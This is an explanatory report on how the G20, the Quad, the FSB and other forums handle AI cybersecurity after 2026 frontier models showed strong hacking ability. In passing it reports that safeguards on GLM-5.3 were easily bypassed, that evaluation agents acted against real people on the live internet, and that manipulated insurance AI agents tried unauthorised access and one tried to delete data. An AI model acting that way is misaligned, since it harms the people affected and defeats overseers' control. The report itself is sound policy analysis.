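# International coordination on AI cybersecurity through the G20, the Quad and global AI governance forums

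## The security problem and the forums that could address it

International coordination on AI cybersecurity means governments working together on the security risks and security uses of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it takes place in bodies that governments set up for other reasons: the G20 of large economies, the G7 of rich democracies, the Quad (Australia, India, Japan and the United States) and the United Nations. Only the AI summits, a series that began in Britain in 2023, were created specifically to address AI.

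AI cybersecurity covers three problems. One is attacks that people carry out with AI. Britain's cyber defence agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers had adopted software meant for red teaming, the practice of attacking a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. Many ran it on cheap open models. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

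Another problem is protecting AI systems and their weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted the weights as a public download, and Meta had no way to recall them.

The last is the use of AI for defence. Software makers can use the same skill that attackers use to find flaws, and then fix them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) previewed remarks by Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, for the launch of the agency's annual report. Horne noted that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing.

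### What changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but held it back from general release. Only members of its Project Glasswing programme received access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. The plan was for software makers to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products before anyone hostile had a comparable tool. The programmer Willison noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that by the day of the announcement the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, some of them in every major operating system and web browser.

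Outside testing supported the claim. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, which are those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from first access to final goal. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a range with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institute later reported that a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and solved a second range in three of ten. However, those networks were small and undefended, and the designers had left a weak route in for the models to find.

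The institute then spent five months building a range without such a route. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the target, Zero Energy, as a company network that had undergone threat modelling and a security design review. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke it in all 12 runs, and the slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

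The test conditions matter as much as the score, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes them most fully. The institute switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated controls but no security team watching it, no cloud systems, no real users and no internet access. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access than the institute had planned, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, but without login credentials. The institute still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing one range does not establish the most a model can do.

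The runs therefore don't show whether a model could stay hidden from people who are looking for it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security, does offer some evidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 52% of evasion exercises and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%, so the newer model was no better at hiding, although it was far better at breaking into networks. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The Zero Energy result was different, apparently because the two testers meant different things by "hardened".

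OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under its definition, a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute's evidence supports the rating on the second criterion.

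Actual harm has grown more slowly than capability. In September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC reported the "marked rise" two months later and added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. On present evidence, AI is mostly making known kinds of attack cheaper and faster. The December result suggests that this will soon change.

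### How long a restricted model stays ahead

Anthropic's restriction gained time, but how much depends on how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, lag behind the best closed models. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months for cyber capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the leading open model on Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months for capability in general.

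A second estimate comes from the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the summer of 2026. The institute matched open models to closed models with similar performance and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a closed model from February on 70 short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on the longer cyber ranges. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute warned that this figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

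In September 2026, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, which is a reason to treat the paper's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's own models with some care. If a lag of six or seven months held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open model of equal skill would appear around May or June 2027. That is only an extrapolation, but six or seven months is the right timescale for planning, and it is shorter than the interval between two G20 summits.

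Commentators disagree about whether a head start of this length is worth having. Uren (2026) argued in Lawfare that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot, since nobody could any longer confine the capability to benign users. The AI Security Institute treats the head start as time to prepare. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's members with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, which supports the institute's view as long as the fixes reach the people who run the software.

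### Why one country cannot handle it alone

Every model named above comes from a company in the United States or China, and the Glasswing members that Bloomberg named are all American. According to Constantin, Britain's institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November, shortly before the public launch. It could do so because OpenAI supplied a copy. A government with no such institute and no domestic developer has little say over a model's safeguards and learns what the model can do at the same time as everyone else.

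The software, meanwhile, is the same everywhere. Mozilla publishes the code of a Firefox security fix some time before the update reaches users. In that interval, an attacker can read the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and build an attack that works against anyone who has not yet updated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which the AI model GLM-5.3 did this on its own for six recent releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has about 200 million users, and no single government has authority over its release schedule.

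Publishing a model's weights removes the remaining means of national control. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. The AI Security Institute points out that publication permanently ends these options, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private machines. A country that banned its own companies from publishing weights would still be exposed to models published by companies elsewhere.

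### The forums compared

Close allies already coordinate. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned that AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin found similar concerns from China's top intelligence official and from the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities and reports to the G20. Forums wider than the Five Eyes differ in who they can bring together and what they can do afterwards.

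| Forum | Members | Legal basis | Decision rule | Secretariat | China | US | India | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | None | Consensus | None; the yearly presidency runs it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quad | Australia, India, Japan, US | None | Consensus | None; the four foreign ministries share the work | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, UK, US; the EU also attends | None | Consensus | None; the yearly presidency runs it | No | Yes | Only as a guest | Yes |
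| AI summits | No fixed list; the host invites | None | Each government decides whether to sign | None; the host runs each summit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Nations | 193 states | UN Charter, a treaty of 1945 | Majority votes in the General Assembly; veto for five states in the Security Council; usually consensus in cyber negotiations | Permanent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Observer without a vote |

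The first difference to consider among these forums is whether China is a member. A forum without China leaves out the country where the leading open-weight developers are based, but members will be reluctant to share details of unpatched flaws if China is present. India belongs to the Quad and the G20 but not the G7, so the Quad is the smallest standing group in which it meets the United States on security matters.

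The G20's lack of a legal basis also has practical effects. In November 2025 the United States, about to take over the presidency, announced that it would not invite South Africa to the summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. South Africa is a member, but the G20 has no charter under which it could appeal. The G20 also has no secretariat, so a project can lapse when the presidency changes hands unless a permanent body has taken it on, such as the Financial Stability Board, which has its own staff in Basel.

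### What each kind of text commits a government to

These forums mostly produce consensus statements, which every member must accept. Any member can therefore block a sentence, so the wording tends to go only as far as the most reluctant government will tolerate. The statements create no legal duty, but they are politically useful because officials can cite them at home to get a budget or a mandate, and abroad to ask why another member has done nothing.

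When members cannot agree, the chair may issue a text alone. In February 2023, G20 finance ministers met in Bengaluru and could not agree on how to describe the war in Ukraine. India, as chair, published a chair's summary with a footnote saying that Russia and China had not accepted two of its paragraphs. Such a summary does not commit the other members, but it can show how far the talks got. Officials reading one should check whether it marks which parts had general support.

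A treaty legally binds the states that ratify it. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001, requires each party to keep a contact point on duty around the clock for urgent requests from the others. Incident sharing needs a similar arrangement. But the convention did not enter into force until July 2004, a delay several times the present lag between closed and open models, and neither China nor India has joined. At the United Nations, most General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, while the Security Council can issue binding decisions.

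### Two tasks for an official

An official who has to make one of these forums useful may be asked for a way to compare test results between countries. Assessments of GLM-5.2 show why this is needed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models, while Britain's institute placed it four to seven months behind. Both can be true, but a minister's sense of urgency would depend on which assessment they read. Scores also depend on the test's settings. The British institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens (the units of text a model processes) or different prompting. Two governments that want to exchange results first have to agree on those settings, along with the starting access, the state of the safeguards and whether defenders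 are present.

The other task is to pass on incident reports, so that when one country has an attack or a near miss, response teams in other countries that run the same software learn of it. The reports may come from attacked companies, developers who notice misuse, or testers, as in July 2026, when agents in one of the AI Security Institute's evaluations acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Test results can wait for a scheduled meeting, but a report of an attack in progress has to reach a named person in another country within hours, and that person needs permission to act on it.

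## What the G20 has agreed and what machinery it has

The G20 has no text devoted to AI cybersecurity, but its communiqués since 2015 include a sentence against the theft of trade secrets, a principle that AI systems should be secure, and much recent language about adopting AI quickly. Officials who want a G20 mandate for a shared evaluation or an incident-sharing arrangement have to base it on this language or get new language adopted.

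### How an item gets adopted

The G20 is an informal forum whose presidency rotates every year, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *G20 chair’s summary analysis Annual Meetings 2025* (2025). The 19 member countries form five groups that take turns holding the presidency, and the countries in each group decide among themselves who will serve. The presiding country chooses the year's priorities, runs the meetings and writes the first draft of nearly every text. By custom it consults the previous and next chairs, but this could not work normally in 2026 because the United States, which held the presidency, shut out its predecessor, South Africa.

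The G20 divides its work between two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors run the finance track, and their deputies do most of the negotiating. Sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, run the other track, which covers nearly everything else, from farming to health. Both tracks have working groups of officials from every member. AI has mostly belonged to the Digital Economy Working Group, on the sherpa side, but each presidency can drop or add groups. South Africa created a task force on AI for 2025. The United States has cut back instead, and in Asheville, North Carolina, finance ministers welcomed the "successful streamlining" of their own track (G20, 2026).

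A proposal usually starts as a note from the presidency, often with a background paper from an outside body such as the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. After the working group discusses it, the presidency circulates a draft, and members send back edits with disputed words in square brackets. Officials settle as many of these disputes as they can before the ministers arrive. The text the ministers accept becomes a ministerial statement, and the sherpas later decide how much of it to carry into the leaders' declaration. A new subject is unlikely to be added at that stage because every member would have to agree. An official who wants a line on AI incidents should therefore contact the presidency's drafters before they write the first draft.

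In principle, a joint statement needs unanimous support, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026), though hosts have some room to decide what counts as unanimous. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in Johannesburg and Argentina declined to endorse the declaration, yet South Africa announced that the summit had adopted it.

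The G20 has no secretariat, so the host's ministries hold the files and the drafting history. The permanent bodies that have carried AI work from one presidency to the next are the OECD, which supplied the text that the 2019 AI principles drew on, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB).

### What earlier presidencies left behind

The G20 made its firmest statement on cyber matters in November 2015, when leaders meeting in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that no country should conduct or support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a competitive advantage. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping had made a similar promise to each other two months earlier. The G20 leaders also affirmed that international law applies to what states do with information technology.

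Model weights are confidential business information, so the Antalya commitment applies to them even though the leaders did not have them in mind. A government would break the commitment by stealing weights for a domestic developer, but not by stealing them for its armed forces, because the text covers only theft for commercial advantage. It also does not cover criminals who act without state backing.

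The G20 adopted its first text on AI itself under Japan's presidency. In June 2019 ministers for trade and the digital economy, meeting in Tsukuba, adopted the G20 AI Principles, taken from a recommendation the OECD had issued the month before. Leaders welcomed them in Osaka three weeks later. One principle is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life, including under foreseeable misuse. It is not binding and includes no test of whether a system meets it, but it is valuable because China, Russia and India accepted it along with the United States.

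India's G20 presidency came closest to producing a cybersecurity text. In August 2023, digital ministers meeting in Bengaluru agreed principles for helping businesses build safety, security, resilience and trust in the digital economy. The principles are voluntary and concern how firms protect themselves, so they have little bearing on what a frontier model can do to those firms. In their New Delhi declaration the following month, G20 leaders favoured a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. The United States put the same word at the head of its own text three years later.

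G20 digital ministers met in Maceió, Brazil, in September 2024 and agreed a consensus declaration. It covered connectivity, digital government, the integrity of information online, and AI, which ministers treated mainly as a matter of development and inequality. Under South Africa's presidency in 2025, several meetings ended with chair's statements, which give later presidencies much less to cite. The finance ministers' fourth meeting that year ended this way, and Reuters noted that such summaries had become a feature of multilateral meetings without a formal consensus.

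### The negotiation in Chapel Hill

Before G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026, a White House official said that the United States would press members not to establish new bodies for overseeing AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, called this a procedural argument because Washington was trying to prevent the creation of institutions that could write rules, rather than proposing the rules it preferred. Canada signalled that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public trust and safety.

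The hosts were Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios. They also invited company leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Huang urged governments to regulate actual rather than hypothetical harm.

Some of the harm had already happened, and members had fallen out over it. In June the United States had temporarily barred foreigners, including European allies, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, described the ban as a signal that Washington did not want its adversaries to get models capable of powerful cyber attacks. In the week of the meeting, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology and criticised Anthropic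 for keeping its strongest models from China.

All the ministers present, including China's and Russia's, nonetheless accepted two texts: a ministerial statement in six parts (called pillars) and the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, a list of 24 non-binding aims. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), Lutnick called consensus in the G20 "no small feat". Both texts are issued in the name of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill", wording that avoids claiming South Africa's agreement.

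### Security in the two Chapel Hill texts

The word "secure" appears 11 times in the G20 ministerial statement and three times in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. Neither text contains "cybersecurity" or any other word with "cyber" in it. Ministers also did not mention attacks, incidents or model weights.

| What "secure" describes | Ministerial statement | Carolina Principles |
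|---|---|---|
| AI, AI models or AI applications | 5 | 0 |
| Development, deployment or adoption | 3 | 2 |
| Digital or other infrastructure | 2 | 1 |
| Real-world testing | 1 | 0 |

The statement uses "secure" 11 times, seven of them paired with "trustworthy", and ministers never define the word or give a way to check it. They use it to describe the sort of AI that a government should want to buy. That touches on one of the three problems of AI cybersecurity, the protection of AI systems, but it does not apply to a model that works exactly as its user intends and breaks into somebody else's network. In the fifth pillar, on standards, ministers "recognize that market competition alongside standards" can help to develop secure models.

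In both texts, ministers want each member to write its own policies and to "preserve national sovereignty" when it governs emerging technologies, though they leave room for "engagement in international discussions". A government that dislikes joint work such as a shared evaluation can quote the sovereignty language and argue that the texts allow only for discussion. A reasonable reply is that this language is about who makes the rules, and that when two institutes exchange test results, each government is still free to decide what to do about them.

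The most useful phrase for an evaluation is in the fifth pillar, where ministers encourage all members to "advance measurement science for AI". Measurement science is the study of how to measure something so that two laboratories with the same object get the same answer. For AI and hacking, that means agreeing on the settings that made the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 so hard to compare. It probably helped that the host was the Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, the American testing body. But ministers did not say that members should advance this science together, and the same sentence mentions international cooperation only "in using AI".

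That sentence also encourages members to promote access to secure and trustworthy models. Less than three months earlier, the host, the United States, had cut off foreign access to two of the strongest models. China could cite the sentence against any future restriction, and the United States could answer that "secure" permits one, because the text doesn't resolve which reading is correct.

The Carolina Principles end with an aim to promote voluntary international cooperation and the sharing of knowledge and best practice. The stated purpose is the development, accessibility and adoption of technology, and ministers did not mention protection. The closest provision to incident sharing is in the statement's sixth pillar, where ministers want international collaboration on "systemic vulnerabilities" and voluntary sharing of information. That passage is about industrial supply chains and data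 on production capacity, so applying it to software flaws would go beyond what ministers meant.

Two other passages are stronger. In the fourth pillar, ministers recognise the importance of enforcing trade secret protections, with remedies against misappropriation. A government that has lost model weights could cite this passage alongside the Antalya commitment. In the second pillar, ministers acknowledge the 2019 AI Principles, so the G20 still refers to the older language about robustness and misuse.

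### Did ministers rule out new oversight bodies?

In the Carolina Principles, ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific frameworks "where appropriate", to confine new regulation to questions that existing law cannot adequately address, and to rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible". These provisions concern rules, so a government could follow all 24 principles and still open an AI security institute, alone or with its neighbours. Bloomberg reported, in an article carried by The Star, that the principles call on members to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance", but the published text contains no such sentence.

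Bloomberg may have described what the United States wanted, or other members may have had the sentence removed. Members do not publish their drafts, so it is hard to tell how much Canada or anyone else changed. Ministers do mention risk-based approaches, fundamental freedoms and protecting their peoples from risks, which suits the Canadian and European positions. Judging by the text, Washington obtained a strong tilt against new rules but not the ban on new bodies.

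The difference matters to an official because opponents of a new institution will probably rely on the press version. It also matters because G20 language has domestic effects. Stan argues that it shapes what national regulators believe they are allowed to do, and that an agreed sentence is harder to undo than a speech.

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice president for technology sovereignty, did not get what she wanted on security. She warned that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely, but said it was "not easy to agree among so many different countries".

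### The finance track and the Financial Stability Board

In the same week, about 200 miles to the west, finance ministers and central bank governors had a blunter document in front of them. It came from the FSB, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor risks that could spread across borders (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The FSB brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, including China, India and the United States, and has contact with about 70 more through regional groups. Its charter states that its decisions create no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) repeats this.

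Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, warned in a letter to the ministers dated 28 August that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk". Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as adding that market confidence could suffer across the whole system, especially because financial firms depend on a few large suppliers.

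If dozens of banks run on the same cloud service, one flaw in it could stop payments at all of them on the same day. Customers who cannot tell which banks are safe may then pull their money out of sound ones too. Bailey therefore told firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Roland (2026), in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*, quotes the letter's argument for acting internationally, that these risks "will not respect national borders".

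Several reports overstated the scope of the warning. Martin and Seers, of Reuters, both wrote that cyber risk from AI was the most immediate concern for the global financial system. In the press release from the FSB (2026), the phrase directly follows a sentence about frontier models, so it most naturally means that cyber risk is the most immediate concern those models raise. Bailey's letter also covered sovereign debt, private credit and borrowing by investors, and the release does not rank AI above them. An official who quotes the letter should use the narrower version.

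Bailey also called on authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment", and the FSB (2026) summary of the letter adds that this should happen "on a global basis". Seers reported from the letter that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of advanced AI. The Chapel Hill texts contain no comparable request.

### What the finance ministers concluded

The finance ministers did not take it up. In their Asheville text of 1 September, they do not mention frontier models or how companies release them. In a paragraph mostly about growth and investment, they recognise the importance of addressing risks from AI, including risks to the financial sector, and of "leveraging AI-enabled innovation to strengthen cyber resilience". This is the text's only explicit reference to cyber security, and it concerns AI as a defence. The ministers also look forward to the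 FSB's final paper on adopting AI, and they support information-sharing against illicit finance in a passage about fraud that mentions criminals' use of AI.

The text went out as a chair's statement because China objected to four of its 17 paragraphs. Those four deal with energy trade and the Strait of Hormuz, trade imbalances, the International Monetary Fund's monitoring of those imbalances, and sovereign debt. A footnote names China, lists the paragraphs, and records that the other members present agreed to the whole text. The sentences on AI are not in the disputed paragraphs, so China accepted them, and an official can cite them as language that every member present supported, which is unusual for a chair's statement.

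Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, suggests that China's negotiators may have been leaving concessions for Xi Jinping to make in person, or that the American hosts insisted on their own wording. Kirton counted 41 commitments in the meeting's statement, of which only one concerned AI and another was related to it. The finance ministers left AI largely to the innovation ministers, who left out cyber security. Kirton also concludes that members made the G20 "a global security governor", but the text offers little support for this on AI.

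The FSB released its final paper six weeks later, on 15 October, after publishing a consultation version in June. The paper sets out 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions that use AI. Four concern how the whole organisation governs AI, and eight cover the life of a particular system. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists all 12.

Under the eleventh, institutions should meet AI-specific cyber threats with risk management, testing, information-sharing and security controls. Under the twelfth, they should manage their dependence on outside AI providers, including the danger that too many firms rely on the same one. In one case study of such risks, a large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files.

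The practices have a gap on the risks of frontier models, which Bailey's August letter emphasized. Orrick (2026), a law firm, noted that the FSB had not developed the consultation version to address these risks, although some of the practices would help firms respond to them. The revisions that DIGIT describes in the final report concern AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. A bank that follows all 12 practices will use AI more carefully and be somewhat better prepared for attackers with more powerful models.

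Bailey wrote to the ministers again on 12 October, three days before their meeting in Bangkok. He named AI as a risk alongside volatile government bonds and private credit, and introduced the reports the FSB was submitting to the G20. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that the safe adoption of AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda in 2027.

The Bangkok meeting seems to have added little on cyber risk. According to the Chinese central bank's readout, published in Yicai's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席二十国集团财长和央行行长会议* (2026), participants found the world economy resilient, worried about trade friction and supported better financial regulation. The bank's governor, Pan Gongsheng, raised AI, but as a danger to share prices. The G7, not the G20, planned the AI risk drills that made news from Bangkok that week, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises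 on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

### Why the finance track went further

By the end of the year, the finance track had produced an official warning, a sentence on cyber resilience that China accepted, and a finished set of practices. The innovation ministers produced none of these, although AI cybersecurity fits their remit better.

The United States had asked for the FSB's work. FSB members prepared the June draft on an accelerated timetable to keep pace with advances in AI, and FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026) quotes a description of the planned final version as "a US G20 deliverable". The request was fairly consistent with the American position in Chapel Hill, which was that members should leave AI to existing regulators in each sector, such as bank supervisors. The FSB's work required no new institution, and supervisors did not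 have to adopt its practices. Stan nevertheless thought it awkward that a warning about AI should come from the kind of multilateral body that the United States was arguing against.

The Financial Stability Board also had staff, and a workstream under Ho Hern Shin, deputy managing director of Singapore's central bank, had already published a draft for public comment when Bailey's letter arrived. The secretariat in Basel could draw on earlier cyber work, including FIRE, its common format for reporting incidents. The process took about four months from consultation to final report, less than the six or seven months by which open models trail the best closed ones on cyber tasks. A working group that depends on the host's ministries could not count on that speed.

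In most countries, bank supervisors can also turn a voluntary practice from Basel into an obligation without a new law, because they can already inspect banks, require them to report incidents and penalise them for weak controls. Innovation ministers mostly have no comparable power over companies in their field. Members' interests are also closer in finance. China and the United States compete to build the strongest models, but neither gains from a failure at a supplier that its own banks use.

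These advantages apply only to the financial system. Bank supervisors cannot tell OpenAI or Zhipu when to release a model, and the sound practices do not help hospitals or water companies. Bailey addressed his request for safe release on a global basis to governments, but no G20 group is responsible for responding to it.

### Miami and the 2027 presidency

G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Donald Trump's golf club in Doral, near Miami, where they are due to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. Adoption would not make the principles binding, but it would mean that leaders, and not only ministers, had endorsed the sentence on national sovereignty. The FSB's practices also came out of the American G20 presidency, so the leaders are likely to include a line welcoming them.

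It is unclear whether the leaders will add anything about AI and cyber security. If they do, the Asheville wording on cyber resilience is the safest choice, since China has already let it through. China's finance minister, Lan Fo'an, told the Bangkok meeting that members should seek consensus and help the host hold a successful summit, according to Yicai's *蓝佛安出席2026年二十国集团财长和央行行长第三次会议 并举行多场双边会见* (2026). Lan also asked members to respect each other's reasonable concerns, which leaves room for further objections.

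The United Kingdom holds the presidency in 2027 and will write the first drafts of G20 texts. It is better placed than most hosts because its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and the governor of its central bank chairs the FSB. A British proposal for a new G20 body on AI would conflict with the American position and, by then, probably with a leaders' text on sovereignty. The United Kingdom could ask the FSB for a report on cyber risk from frontier models, a subject the FSB left out of its sound practices, without creating a new body.

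## What the Quad has agreed and what machinery it has

Unlike the G20, the Quad has had its own cybersecurity partnership since 2022, with one of its four members leading on each subject. On 17 November 2026 its leaders announced "enhanced" cooperation in a single sentence that included no task, budget or date. The older texts are more useful to an official who wants to use the Quad.

### How work passes between levels

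Australia, India, Japan and the United States first acted as a group after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. They revived the Quad in 2017 after an earlier attempt had lapsed. PINA, a Pacific news agency, calls it an "informal strategic forum". The Quad has no treaty, secretariat or common budget, and each government pays for its part of a project from its national budget.

Leaders launch the main programmes. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, says their summits build on the work of the foreign ministers, who have met at least once a year since 2019. Sherpas check progress between those meetings. IANS's *Quad officials discuss strengthening capabilities to deter cyber threats* (2026) describes one such review, which India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, hosted in New Delhi in September.

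Specialist groups of officials do the detailed work. The Senior Cyber Group, which leaders created in 2021, handles cyber security. When the group met in Sydney in March 2022, Tech Observer wrote that it would report to the leaders. This gave the group authority at home but made its work depend on the leaders continuing to meet.

### What the members agreed from 2022 to 2024

Leaders launched the Quad Cybersecurity Partnership in Tokyo in May 2022. According to HSToday's *Cybersecurity Cooperation on the Tokyo Summit Agenda*, Australia leads on critical infrastructure, India on supply chains, Japan on the workforce and the United States on software security standards. The four governments also planned to coordinate their standards for the software they buy. This would have given suppliers that wanted contracts in all four countries a commercial reason to build safer products.

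The partnership also covered information sharing between national computer emergency response teams (another name for CSIRTs), such as lessons learned and best practices, which teams exchange after an incident is over. The Senior Cyber Group went further in New Delhi in January 2023, adopting long-term aims that included using machine learning for cyber defence and setting up secure channels for response teams and companies to exchange information on threats. Those channels are the closest the Quad has come to an incident-sharing arrangement.

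Leaders issued joint principles on secure software and on critical infrastructure that May. In December the Quad Senior Cyber Group met in Tokyo and discussed the use of AI and machine learning, but its press release contains no plan for either. The officials were more specific about security labels for internet-connected devices such as cameras and routers, and wanted each country to recognise the others' labels. A shared evaluation of an AI model requires the same kind of trust, because one government has to rely on another's test.

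The last detailed list dates from the leaders' summit in Wilmington, Delaware, in September 2024. narendramodi.in's *Fact Sheet* (2024) records a plan to harmonise software standards and more than 85,000 participants in the previous year's Quad Cyber Challenge (a public awareness campaign). On threat information, the members promised only to coordinate more closely, "including on policy responses to sharing", which is much vaguer than the 2023 language on secure channels. The drafting was also hasty. The version on the Indian prime minister's website says the members have "[developed/released]" an action plan on undersea cables, which leaves it unclear whether the plan had been released.

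The technology section of the same fact sheet contains a better basis for joint testing. A Quad subgroup on standards had started two dialogues between officials and outside experts on frameworks for AI conformity assessment (checking whether a product meets a standard). The members did not mention hacking ability, but an official could propose it as a subject for these dialogues.

These years produced few finished results. *Enhancing the Quad's cybersecurity cooperation to counter Chinese cyberattacks* (Lozinskaya, 2025) cites the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which counted two main cyber achievements by the Quad's leadership-level working groups since January 2021: the Cyber Challenge and the principles on critical infrastructure. That count is slightly low because it omits the software principles, though including them would add only another set of principles.

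### What lapsed while leaders did not meet

India was due to host a summit in 2025. Relations between Washington and New Delhi worsened over tariffs that year, and the leaders did not meet again until November 2026, almost 26 months after Wilmington. The Stimson Center's *Takeaways from the Quad Foreign Ministers Meeting* notes that by May 2026 there were questions about whether the grouping would continue.

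The foreign ministers kept meeting, but their agenda gave less attention to cybersecurity. They grouped the Quad's work under four headings: maritime and transnational security, economic prosperity and security, critical and emerging technology, and humanitarian assistance. The Quad Foreign Ministers' *Factsheet* (2026), issued in New Delhi in May, has 16 entries, none of them a cybersecurity programme. It omits the Cyber Challenge, the software standards, the device labels and the exchange between response teams. Its one AI project is for farming and provides more than $6 million for six research teams.

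Officials may have continued some of this work without publicity, and no member has announced an end to the 2022 partnership. Before building on any part of the partnership, an official should check whether the lead country still has someone assigned to that part.

### The meetings of 2026

The foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May, seven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In their joint statement (Quad Foreign Ministers, 2026), they expressed concern about North Korea's malicious cyber activities and online scam centres in Southeast Asia, but they did not mention AI as a tool for attackers. The Nation Thailand reported that they left without a date for a leaders' summit. They met again in Manila on 22 July and issued a release on cooperation with ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states (Quad Foreign Ministers, 2026).

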